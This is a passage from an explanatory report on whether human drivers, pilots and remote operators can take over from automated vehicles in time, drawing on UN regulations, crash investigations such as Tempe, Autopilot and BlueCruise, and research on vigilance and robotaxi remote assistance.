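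- For a failure that affects the system, it must ask immediately.

There are two exceptions for emergencies. After a severe failure of the system or the vehicle, the car may start the minimum risk manoeuvre at once. When a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself. The regulation defines a collision as imminent if the car could not avoid it by braking at less than 5 m/s². With a stationary obstacle, the car reaches that point about 1.7 seconds before it would hit the obstacle at 60 km/h, and about 3.6 seconds before at 130 km/h.

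If a car travelling at 130 km/h first detects a stopped lorry 6 seconds ahead, it cannot give the driver 10 seconds to take over before it would reach the lorry at that speed. The system is still responsible for driving after it issues the takeover demand, so it must slow down without waiting for the driver. In such cases, how quickly the driver responds matters less than whether the system can handle the hazard itself.

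Ten seconds is a reasonable wait by the standard of the experiments, and longer than the average recommendation of 8.65 seconds. If takeover times are lognormally distributed, about one in 80 of the older drivers who were reading would take longer than ten seconds, as would fewer than one in 1,000 of the young drivers given the urgent request. If the driver misses the deadline, the car should then stop, which carries its own risks on a motorway but is better than leaving the car uncontrolled.

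The regulation also requires the car to monitor whether the driver is available to take over. At least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, must have confirmed this within the last 30 seconds. If not, the car must warn the driver, and if the driver doesn't respond within 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand. Any on-board display showing something unrelated to driving must then switch off automatically, according to UNECE, the UN body behind the regulation. This doesn't affect a phone or tablet in the driver's hands, and delays in the experiments were longest when drivers were holding such devices.

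After a demand to take back control, taking hold of the wheel ends automated driving only if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example from the direction of their gaze. This partly guards against a driver who grabs the wheel without looking, but a camera cannot check whether the driver has understood what they see.

The weakest point is the exception for severe failures. Under the regulation, the system may then no longer be able to meet the requirements, and it only has to aim for a safe handover. A driver may get less than 10 seconds to take over when the car is least able to compensate for a slow response.

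### What the 2026 rules add

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that writes vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in general, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules, UN Regulation No. 185 and the parallel Global Technical Regulation No. 26, are not limited to lane keeping on motorways.

The new rules distinguish features that need a "fallback user", who must resume control on request, from features that do not. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary of the technical regulation by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, the car must verify that the fallback user is ready before it transfers control. If the fallback user is missing or does not respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition".

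A driver is ready to take over if they are "suitably engaged" at the moment of transfer. This includes touching the steering wheel and, in the wording that GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records, looking at "the" area relevant to the driving task. Both signs are useful, but neither shows that the driver has understood the situation. The wording also refers to a single area, although a driver who is about to change lanes needs to look in more than one place.

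Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council raised similar objections in the autumn. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises their proposals, none of which is law. The proposals would require the user to be physically positioned to operate the controls and to have responded appropriately to the transfer. The user's gaze could move between several relevant areas. The car would hand over control gradually and could take it back if the person was driving unsafely.

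Other proposals concern time. The adopted text does not clearly define when a system-initiated handover begins, so nobody can say exactly how much time a user had. One proposal would make clear that an early notice telling the user to prepare does not start the handover procedure. Another would require the car to enter a mitigated risk condition without trying to hand over if there is too little time for a safe transition. The car would also have to enter that condition if the user was still not suitably engaged when the available time ran out.

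These proposals refer to the time available for the transition but don't specify it in seconds. The new rules appear to leave the figure to the manufacturer, who must also present a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that the system is safe. This is consistent with the experimental findings, since no single number fits every driver and road. However, the outcome then depends on how rigorously approval authorities question the manufacturer's evidence, and averages from practised volunteers in a simulator would be poor evidence. The same group proposed that the new rules should suspend activities the car provides, such as films, at the start of a handover, as the more specific UN Regulation No. 157 already requires for on-board displays.

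As of early December 2026, UN Regulation No. 185 is not in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, opening a six-month period for objections. The regulation will stand as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the underlying agreement object. It could take effect at the end of January 2027.

The global technical regulation belongs to a separate agreement, whose members include the United States, and each country has to start its own process to bring the rules into national law. A country can decline to adopt the rules if it gives written notice of its reasons, according to *NHTSA's Notice and Request for Comment (2026)*. Further changes to both texts are likely, with final drafts due by [January 2029](#).

 

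### When certification assumed a few seconds: the Boeing 737 MAX

Investigators could compare the response time assumed for Boeing 737 MAX pilots with what pilots did. The aircraft had an automatic function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, following guidance that pilots would recognise such a problem in about one second and respond within another three.

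Sensor errors triggered MCAS on two flights that ended in crashes. On Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, the captain repeatedly countered it with the electric trim switches, which move the stabiliser back. MCAS could activate again five seconds after each correction, and it did so more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to counter MCAS. The crash killed all 189 people on board. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault, switched off the electric trim and landed safely, with a third pilot in the cockpit to help.

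The preliminary report on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, from March 2019, shows that the pilots first used the electric trim against MCAS about 12 seconds after it activated. The first officer called for the cut-out switches after about 35 seconds. The crew then could not move the stabiliser by hand. The electric trim later came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

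The time to a first action is a poor measure of recovery. For example, the Lion Air captain counteracted MCAS many times, but each correction left the fault in place. To end it, the crew had to diagnose it while a stall warning shook the control column and their instruments disagreed about speed and altitude.

Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in 2019 that the assumptions about crew response followed industry guidelines but "turned out to be incorrect". A US congressional investigation reported in 2020 that, years before the crashes, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

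In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board found that the crews on the two accident flights and on the earlier Lion Air flight had not responded as Boeing assumed. Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the sensor failure behind it, so the test pilots did not face the other alarms that such a failure triggers. The board recommended that manufacturers account for all the alerts a failure can set off when they estimate how pilots will respond.

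## What do crash investigations show about when supervisors acted?

Volunteers in a takeover experiment know they will probably have to take over soon, and the car usually alerts them when they must. A driver in ordinary traffic may supervise a car for months before it misses a hazard, and the car may give no warning when it does. Crash investigations show how much time some of these drivers had to respond and what they did in that time.

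### Hundreds of Autopilot crashes

The largest investigation of this kind was EA22002, in which the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), examined Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes initially reported as possibly involving Autopilot. For 446 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022, investigators examined video, data recorders and vehicle logs. For the other 510, up to August 2023, they relied mainly on Tesla's accounts, with video and logs for some.

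Investigators set aside 377 crashes because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or had nothing to do with the crash, or the evidence was unclear. The largest remaining group was 211 frontal crashes, in which the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen were fatal. In another 145 crashes, the car lost traction on a wet or slippery road and usually left its lane almost at once, so even a watchful driver had little time to react. In another 111, the driver appeared to have overridden the steering by accident.

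For 109 of the frontal crashes, the investigators could measure how long before impact an engaged driver could have seen the hazard. The braking formula from the first section converts this into the time available to start braking. The table assumes a stationary obstacle and hard braking at 7 m/s².

| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes | Time left to start braking at 70 mph | Time left at 45 mph |
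|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s or more | 19 (17%) | at least 7.8 s | at least 8.6 s |
| 5 to 10 s | 40 (37%) | 2.8 to 7.8 s | 3.6 to 8.6 s |
| 2 to 5 s | 42 (39%) | none to 2.8 s | 0.6 to 3.6 s |
| Under 2 s | 8 (7%) | none | none to 0.6 s |

In the top two rows, which cover 59 of the 109 crashes, a driver who was watching could probably have stopped. The margin is thin at motorway speed if the hazard was visible for only 5 seconds, because that leaves 2.8 seconds to start braking, about the average takeover time in the experiments. In the third row, which covers 42 crashes, stopping was possible in some cases but not others. At 70 mph, an alert driver could have stopped in time with 4.5 seconds of visibility, but almost nobody could have with 2.5 seconds, although steering might still have worked. NHTSA pointed out that even when a hazard was visible for less than 2 seconds, a prompt response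 could have made the crash less severe.

Most drivers responded late or not at all. In 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators could establish the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. In 78%, the driver did not steer or steered only in the last second. Braking that late at 70 mph only reduces the impact speed to about 52 mph.

NHTSA did not publish a breakdown of drivers' responses by how long the hazard was visible. However, if all 135 incidents are among the 143 frontal crashes it studied in detail, at least 27 of the 59 drivers who had at least 5 seconds to see the hazard braked in the last second or not at all. The true number is probably much higher, because it would be as low as 27 only if nearly everyone who braked earlier was among those 59.

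Tesla recalled the affected cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings to drivers. When NHTSA closed its investigation, it concluded that Autopilot's checks on driver engagement were too weak for a system that people could use so freely. It also found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. The crashes in the analysis happened before the recall, so they cannot show whether the new warnings helped.

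### When Autopilot gave up control

An earlier stage of the investigation covered 16 crashes into emergency and road-maintenance vehicles. Fortune (2022) reported that, on average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact. A driver who first looked up at that moment could not have stopped from motorway speed, however quick their reactions.

But in the crashes with video, the emergency vehicles should have been visible for an average of 8 seconds before impact. A Level 2 driver is supposed to respond to the road without waiting for a warning from the car. At 70 mph, a driver with 8 seconds can wait nearly 6 before braking and still stop in time. Many of these drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but took no action. Automatic emergency braking slowed the car in about half the cases.

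Because of the late handover, recording only whether Autopilot was on at impact would miss some of these crashes. NHTSA's reporting rules therefore cover any sufficiently serious crash in which a Level 2 system was in use during the previous 30 seconds.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself around a mapped test route. The operator, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and from a camera facing the operator. The timeline below follows the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

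| Time before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | Travelling at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the pedestrian and classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other"; the car predicts no conflict | Looking down |
| 2.6 s | Classes her as a bicycle, still outside its path | Looking down |
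| 1.5 s | Classes her as "other", partly in its lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Classes her as a bicycle in its path; a one-second suppression of braking begins | Looking down |
| About 1 s | Braking still suppressed | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 s | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Travelling at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |
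| 0.7 s after impact | Under the operator's control | Brakes |

The car detected the pedestrian early but never correctly predicted her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. Its software also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had introduced the one-second suppression because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The suppression applied whenever avoiding a collision needed braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking. During that second, the car checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over, but she received no alert when the second began. If the car still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits after that second, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. Braking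 at 7 m/s² from the 1.2-second mark would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph, if the brakes had reached that rate at once.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its experimental system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the pedestrian's movement. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

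When the radar first detected the pedestrian, the car was still coming out of a bend, and even an attentive driver might not have been looking in her direction. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds and about 74 metres before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking within 1.9 seconds of that point, or within 3.5 seconds of the first detection.

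These figures understate the time the operator had, because they appear to subtract the full 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop. A car that brakes evenly covers half the distance it would cover at a steady speed in the same time, so only half of the 2.1 seconds should be subtracted. With the NTSB's distances and braking force, the limits are about 2.7 and 4.3 seconds. The operator looked up about a second before impact, too late for even instant braking to stop the car before it reached the pedestrian.

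Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road without incident.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the system had sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. She could therefore take over promptly when alerted, but she could not notice a hazard that the car had failed to recognise while she was looking at a phone. Takeover times measured after an alarm are a poor guide to failures of this kind, because the mistake that creates the danger also prevents the warning.

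Uber had made the task harder a few months earlier by removing the second employee from its test cars. Its cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The checks they did make between April 2017 and February 2018 identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones.

### The two BlueCruise crashes

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways. A camera on the steering column tracks where they are looking. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in early 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles at night. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

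The first crash was in San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February. A Honda had stopped in the centre lane of a lit and nearly empty motorway, and the Ford hit it at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver. The line of sight to the Honda was about 400 metres, or 12 seconds at that speed.

The Ford driver had been following directions to a charging station on the central screen. The camera system alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact, each time because he had looked away for at least 5 seconds without a break. In the last 5 seconds his gaze alternated as follows:

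- screen for 1.4 seconds, then road for 0.4 seconds
- screen for 1.6 seconds, then road for 0.4 seconds
- screen for 1.0 second, then road for 0.2 seconds

He spent 4 of those 5 seconds looking at the screen, but the system classed him as attentive. It warned drivers only after they had looked away for 5 continuous seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. A driver could therefore look at a screen for 4.8 seconds out of every 5 without triggering an alert.

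This driver had less warning than the 12-second line of sight suggests, because a distant stopped car looks much like a moving one. A driver can tell that the gap is closing when the car ahead appears to grow, and driving researchers often assume that people notice this once its visual angle grows by about 0.003 radians per second. For a car of width *w* at distance *d*, approached at speed *v*, the growth rate is about *wv*/*d*². A car 1.75 metres wide, approached at 74.7 mph, reaches the threshold at about 140 metres, just over 4 seconds before impact. Hard braking would use 2.4 of those seconds, leaving a little under 2 seconds to react.

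Other cues could have alerted the Ford driver sooner. Some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on, and a driver who kept watching could have seen that it was not moving relative to the roadside. Changing lanes also takes less time than stopping. The driver of a Chevrolet ahead of the Ford, who was driving manually, avoided the same Honda with a quick lane change. The NTSB concluded that the Ford driver had enough time to at least begin an evasive manoeuvre. That conclusion is reasonable, but the 12-second figure overstates the driver's margin, and the visibility times in the Autopilot investigation may also overstate it.

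The second crash happened in Philadelphia on 3 March, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The Ford was going about 72 mph when it hit a Hyundai that had stopped behind a broken-down Toyota. The drivers of both stationary cars died. Because the road curved, the Ford's driver could see the Hyundai from only about 160 metres away. At her speed, she would reach it in about 5 seconds and had to start braking within 2.8 seconds to stop in time. At the speed limit, she would have had 7.9 seconds before reaching it and about 6.5 seconds to start braking.

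The 5 seconds may be an overestimate. A car ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped vehicles shortly before the crash and may have hidden them until late. The Ford's recorder kept only the last 2 seconds of data, which is too little to tell. The driver of the car ahead avoided the stopped vehicles but then lost control and hit the barriers, which shows that a driver can respond in time to avoid one collision and still have another.

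The Ford driver had an estimated blood alcohol level of 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, well over the legal limit of 0.08. She appeared to be holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel, but for the last 5 seconds before the crash the camera system recorded her as looking through the windscreen. When investigators had another driver look straight at a phone held above the wheel in the same model of car, the system consistently recorded his gaze as on the road.

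These two crashes are weaker evidence about ordinary supervision than they may seem. The NTSB attributed both partly to overreliance on the automation, but the Philadelphia crash also involved alcohol and speeding, which can cause such a crash in any car. The San Antonio crash is clearer evidence because investigators found no sign that the Ford driver was drunk or tired.

### Why people with time to act did not

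Part of the explanation is that people are bad at watching for rare events. During the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals towards the end of a watch. His volunteers watched a pointer that stepped around a blank dial once a second, and had to respond when it occasionally made a double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after half an hour than at the start, although they had nothing else to do. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement.

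A brief glance is also less useful when hazards are rare. The NTSB cites laboratory studies in which people watched short clips of traffic. Viewers could usually detect a hazard from about a quarter to half a second of footage when half the clips contained one, but they missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57% of trials when only 1% did. In the last 5 seconds before the crash, the San Antonio driver's longest look at the road was 0.4 seconds. He was on an empty motorway and had no reason to expect a stopped car.

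Long glances away also slow the response that follows. In a simulator study that the NTSB describes, hazards appeared only after drivers had looked back at the road, leaving about 2.5 seconds before a collision. Drivers who had looked at an in-car display for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of 2 seconds to respond, and some crashed. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds and avoided every collision.

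*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes the wider problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers could not automate. The remaining jobs include monitoring, for which people are poorly suited, and taking over when the machine fails. Taking over demands more skill than normal running, but the operator now gets less practice.

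People who supervise a reliable machine also come to believe that they don't need to watch it. If a car mishandles one hazard every 10,000 miles, a person who drives 30 miles a day with the system on would wait about 11 months, on average, for the first failure. Until then, looking away would have no visible consequences. According to the NTSB, experiments in several industries have found that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails. Engineers call this overreliance, or automation complacency.

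The same pattern appears in cars. Research that the NTSB reviewed found that drivers did more tasks unrelated to driving with newer systems, which could steer for longer without interruption, than with older ones from the same manufacturer. Owners' beliefs matter too. In a survey of people with Level 2 cars from three manufacturers, 12% to 52%, depending on the make, were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving.

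Vigilance decrement and overreliance call for different remedies. Breaks, a second observer or a more active role may help someone whose attention fades despite real effort, but someone who has decided that the car can cope needs a reason to doubt it. The Tempe operator's behavior fits overreliance better, because she started her show before the car left the depot, when she had not yet done any monitoring that could have tired her. But the records cannot show how much the automation contributed to her distraction, since people also look at phones in cars they steer themselves.

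Drivers can also crash while watching the road. In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues published experiments in which 76 people supervised a very reliable car on a test track for about half an hour, until it failed to avoid an object in its path. Twenty-one crashed although they could see the object, and many of them had expected the car to deal with it. In terms of the central inequality, these drivers noticed the hazard in time but made the wrong decision about who had to act.

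### Evidence that people can stay attentive

Other studies suggest that failures like these are uncommon. Lex Fridman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded the owners of 21 Teslas during everyday driving. Their 2019 paper covered about 112,000 miles with Autopilot on and nearly 19,000 disengagements. They concluded that the drivers generally stayed alert enough to deal with difficult situations.

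This is consistent with the crash investigations, because a few thousand successful takeovers cannot rule out a failure rate that matters across a large fleet. Even if nobody failed in 10,000 takeovers, the true rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000. The owners also knew that cameras were recording them, and early buyers of a new technology may be more attentive to it than later ones. In other studies of drivers on real roads, which the NTSB summarises, people using Level 2 systems handled phones and screens more than they did when driving manually, and looked away from the road for longer at a time. Drivers can look away more often on quiet roads and still catch nearly every problem.

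In 2020 Waymo published an analysis of 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix, Arizona, with trained safety drivers on board. For the times a driver had taken over, the company simulated what the car would have done otherwise. Based on the simulations, 29 takeovers had prevented contact with another road user or an object. That count depends on Waymo's assumptions about how other road users would have behaved, but the analysis is one of the few attempts to measure successful interventions.

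Uber's programme had a better record than the Tempe crash alone would suggest. Its cars had covered the route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. Between September 2016 and the crash, Uber recorded 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle struck the Uber car. In one, the operator steered away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. Some of the safe laps must have depended on operators who were watching, but the figures don't show how many.

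Supervision of the supervisors is probably what distinguishes a good programme. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and monitored their attention in real time. It also limited its tests to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, which gave operators more time to respond. Because Uber made these changes together, nobody can say how much each contributed.

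### What driver monitoring can and cannot detect

Early Level 2 systems checked attention by measuring small forces on the steering wheel. These forces indicate that a hand is on the wheel, but they are a poor guide to where the driver is looking. The drivers in the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA investigated had met Tesla's monitoring requirements.

A trial by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, suggests that drivers learn to satisfy such checks without necessarily watching the road. In the trial, published in 2024, 14 people drove a Tesla for a month and covered more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. They set off 3,858 attention warnings, about half of them while they had at least one hand on the wheel. As the weeks passed, they let the warnings escalate less often, but they also took their hands off again sooner after each warning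 stopped.

Cameras are a clear improvement because they track where the driver is looking, but their value depends on the rules applied to that data. The NTSB compared the system in the two Fords with the current requirements of Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme.

| | Ford system in the 2024 crashes | Euro NCAP requirement |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 s | Alert after 3 s |
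| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Alert after a total of 10 s within 30 s |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 s | 2 s |
| Phone at the top of the steering wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

The NTSB estimated that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 seconds in roughly the last half-minute before the crash. His glances at the road in the last 5 seconds would not have reset a Euro NCAP counter, because none lasted close to 2 seconds. It is unclear whether an alert would have come early enough, since the detailed gaze record covers only those 5 seconds and he may have looked at the road for longer before that. The 3-second rule would have helped more predictably, because each of his two earlier alerts would have come at least 2 seconds sooner.

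An alert also helps only if it changes what the driver does next. The San Antonio driver received two alerts in the last half-minute before impact and went back to the screen after both. The Philadelphia driver received one 26 seconds before impact. Both cars' systems could eventually slow the vehicle if the driver kept ignoring alerts, but a short look at the road was enough to keep them from doing so.

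The NTSB has recommended that NHTSA require driver monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road and distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026. These measures should reduce the number of drivers who look away for long periods, but not the number who watch the road and expect the car to brake.

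### What the records leave out

Crash files contain the cases in which intervention failed. Suppose 10,000 drivers each meet a hazard that their car has missed, and 9,900 brake in time. Investigators see only the other 100, nearly all of whom will have braked late or not at all. They would see the same pattern if 2,000 drivers had failed to brake in time. NHTSA's 82% figure therefore describes drivers who crashed, and it can't be used to estimate how often supervisors miss hazards.

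Comparing crash rates avoids part of this problem, because it includes the trips that ended safely. An IIHS study cited by the NTSB compared Nissan and BMW cars with Level 2 systems to similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. The Level 2 cars did not crash less often. This suggests any benefit from the extra automation was small or was cancelled out by inattention, but the study covered older models, from 2013 to 2019.

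Many crashes are never reported to the regulator. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post in an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later when NTSB investigators called. The Philadelphia car had automatically sent Ford some crash data, but the data did not show whether BlueCruise was on. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes with Level 2 systems, about 85% of the reported US total, while nine manufacturers reported fewer than ten each. Much of that gap probably reflects how well each company can detect crashes, so the totals should not be used to rank the systems.

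Tesla's own data have gaps too. As NHTSA noted, the company mostly receives data from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of the crashes that US police record. Less severe crashes, including some in which a late intervention reduced the damage, are the most likely to be missing from the data.

Even a well-documented crash may lack data from the critical seconds. In the San Antonio crash, the module that should have stored the forward camera images and the sensors' detections recorded nothing. Investigators also know that the hazard was there when they judge when it became visible, so it can seem more obvious to them than it was to someone with no reason to look for it.

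A disengagement occurs when an automated car returns control to a person or a person takes it. Unlike crash investigations, counts of disengagements include interventions that worked, but they are hard to compare between companies. For years California required companies testing automated cars there to publish their counts annually. The companies drove on different roads and judged for themselves which takeovers safety had required. A count could also be high because cautious drivers took over early, or low because inattentive drivers missed problems that happened to resolve themselves.

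A total count of disengagements is almost no use for judging whether people intervened in time, because it combines different kinds of events. Uber's self-driving system disengaged by design when a car left the mapped area, and suddenly when a sensor failed. Operators could also disengage it by braking, steering or accelerating. They then had 10 seconds to press one of two icons on a tablet, one for potentially hazardous situations and the other mostly for odd behaviour by the car. To be useful for judging timing, each record would need to show when the hazard became visible, when the person acted and what would have happened otherwise.

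## Can remote staff help a driverless car in time?

A Level 4 taxi has nobody in the driver's seat to notice a hazard, but the company that runs it usually has remote staff who can help over a mobile network. Most of them do not watch the road continuously. Waymo's agents, for example, respond only when a car sends a request. Agents who wait for requests do not have to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving, but they cannot correct a mistake that the car has not detected, such as the Uber car's failure to predict the pedestrian's path in Tempe.

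Much of the public information about this work comes from an inquiry by US Senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026. His office published the findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, along with the companies' replies.

### Advice and remote driving

In remote driving, a distant person steers, brakes and accelerates the car. Delay means that the driver reacts to an old picture and each correction reaches the car late. In remote assistance, the car keeps driving itself while a distant person advises it, so delay mostly makes the car wait longer.

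All seven companies use remote assistance, but only Tesla said its staff may also drive the cars remotely. Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane beside the hard shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

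### What happens when a car sends a request

The details vary between companies, but a typical request runs as follows:

1. The car detects a situation that it cannot interpret or may not handle alone, such as an unusual road closure. Motional's cars have usually stopped or slowed to a very low speed by this point. Waymo's cars may send a request even when they could confidently carry on.
2. The car sends its question, sometimes with a proposed plan.
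3. The request waits for a free agent. Waymo accepts only an agent with certification for that type of request.
4. The agent looks at the video and other data. Zoox's staff can also see what the car intends to do.
5. The agent answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another path. At a blocked pick-up area, a Motional agent might suggest two lane changes to get around the queue.
6. The car checks the answer against its current surroundings, then follows, delays or rejects it.

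The final check is meant to catch advice that was sensible when the agent gave it but has since become unsafe. In an example from Waymo's letter to the senator, a car waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. May Mobility's system also blocks commands that have expired.

Waymo put the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds", including transmission and the agent's review. It added that the car resolves the vast majority of requests by itself before an agent answers. Those requests cause little delay, but they can still occupy an agent.

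### The delays that companies reported

The companies gave one-way latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and agent. The round-trip column doubles each figure, except for Motional, which gave a separate figure for each direction.

| Company | One-way latency | Approximate round trip |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms (median) | 300 ms |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms (median) | 500 ms |
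| May Mobility | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms | 200–280 ms; worst case 1 s |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 400 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back | 380 ms |
| Zoox | Worst case 333 ms | Worst case 666 ms |

Aurora and Tesla gave none.

These figures leave out much of the time that matters. Markey had asked how long a person took to start handling a car's request, and how long the car took to act on the person's input. Most of the published figures instead describe network delay. Waymo stated that its latency excludes the time needed to assign, review and answer a request. A car could therefore wait minutes for help even with an excellent connection.

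The figures are also hard to compare because some are medians, some are typical ranges and some are worst cases. A median does not show how slow the slowest connections are. May Mobility's worst case is more than three times its usual latency, and Waymo did not give a worst case.

### Could a person drive with these delays?

Markey's office cited a 2019 simulator study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but did not specify whether it meant one-way or round-trip latency. If the threshold is for the round trip, which is the delay a remote driver experiences, only May Mobility's usual latency is below it. Waymo's US centres are at the threshold, and Nuro, Motional and Waymo's overseas centres are above it. If the threshold is for one direction, most of the usual latencies are below it, but the worst cases are not.

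Neither reading gives a safe limit for advice. According to Markey's office, no research or federal standard has identified the latency at which remote assistance becomes dangerous. A single limit would be difficult to choose because an extra half-second matters little when a parked car needs help with a road closure.

Tesla limits the danger of remote driving mainly by restricting speed. Its letter describes direct control as a last resort, used to move a car out of an awkward position without waiting for someone to reach it. An operator can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the car then caps its speed at 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla says the car must be stationary when remote control begins. The system must also verify the connection before it accepts commands.

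The braking formula from the first section shows how much the speed limit helps. Suppose the round-trip latency is 0.5 seconds, the operator takes 1 second to respond to an obstacle, and the car brakes at 7 m/s².

| Speed | Distance covered during the latency | Distance covered during the response | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 2.2 m | 4.5 m | 1.4 m | 8.1 m |
| 35 mph | 7.8 m | 15.6 m | 17.5 m | 41 m |

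At 10 mph, the operator still needs about 8 metres to stop, which is more than the space around many badly parked cars, so a low speed makes a collision milder but does not prevent it. In July 2026, the German-language article *Crash mit Teslas Robotaxi* (2026) described the first Tesla crash report to list a remote operator as the cause. The operator had driven a Model Y into a tree stump, without major damage. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, noted that the filing classified the crash as a remote operator collision.

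### When every agent is busy

An agent can help several cars because each one needs help only some of the time. Researchers who study teams of robots call the number of robots that one person can serve the "fan-out". The usual estimate, which Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich helped to develop in the early 2000s, is:

**fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time**

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person spends on it each time it needs attention. If a car drives for 9 minutes between requests and each request takes 1 minute, one agent can serve ten cars. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that requests never overlap.

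Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. If each request took one minute, the agents could handle 4,200 requests an hour, and 1.4 requests an hour from each car would keep them all busy. This is an illustration, not an estimate of Waymo's workload, because no company disclosed how often its cars request help.

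The limit depends heavily on the assumption that each request takes one minute. Waymo told the senator that an interaction typically lasts only seconds. At 20 seconds each, the limit would be 4.2 requests per car per hour. But the 70 agents include the team that handles collisions, speaks to the police and arranges towing, so not all of them are always free for ordinary questions.

Waymo's cars covered more than 4 million miles a week, or nearly 24,000 miles an hour on average. If each request took an agent one minute, the agents would all be busy when the fleet sent a request about every 5.7 miles. At busy times of day, fewer requests per mile would be enough to occupy them all, unless Waymo put more agents on duty.

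Queues can form before the agents reach that limit. The next table uses a standard queueing formula, which assumes that requests arrive independently and that their lengths vary randomly around one minute.

| Requests per car per hour | Share of agents' time in use | Average wait for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 71% | Almost none |
| 1.26 | 90% | 2.5 s |
| 1.37 | 98% | 35 s |
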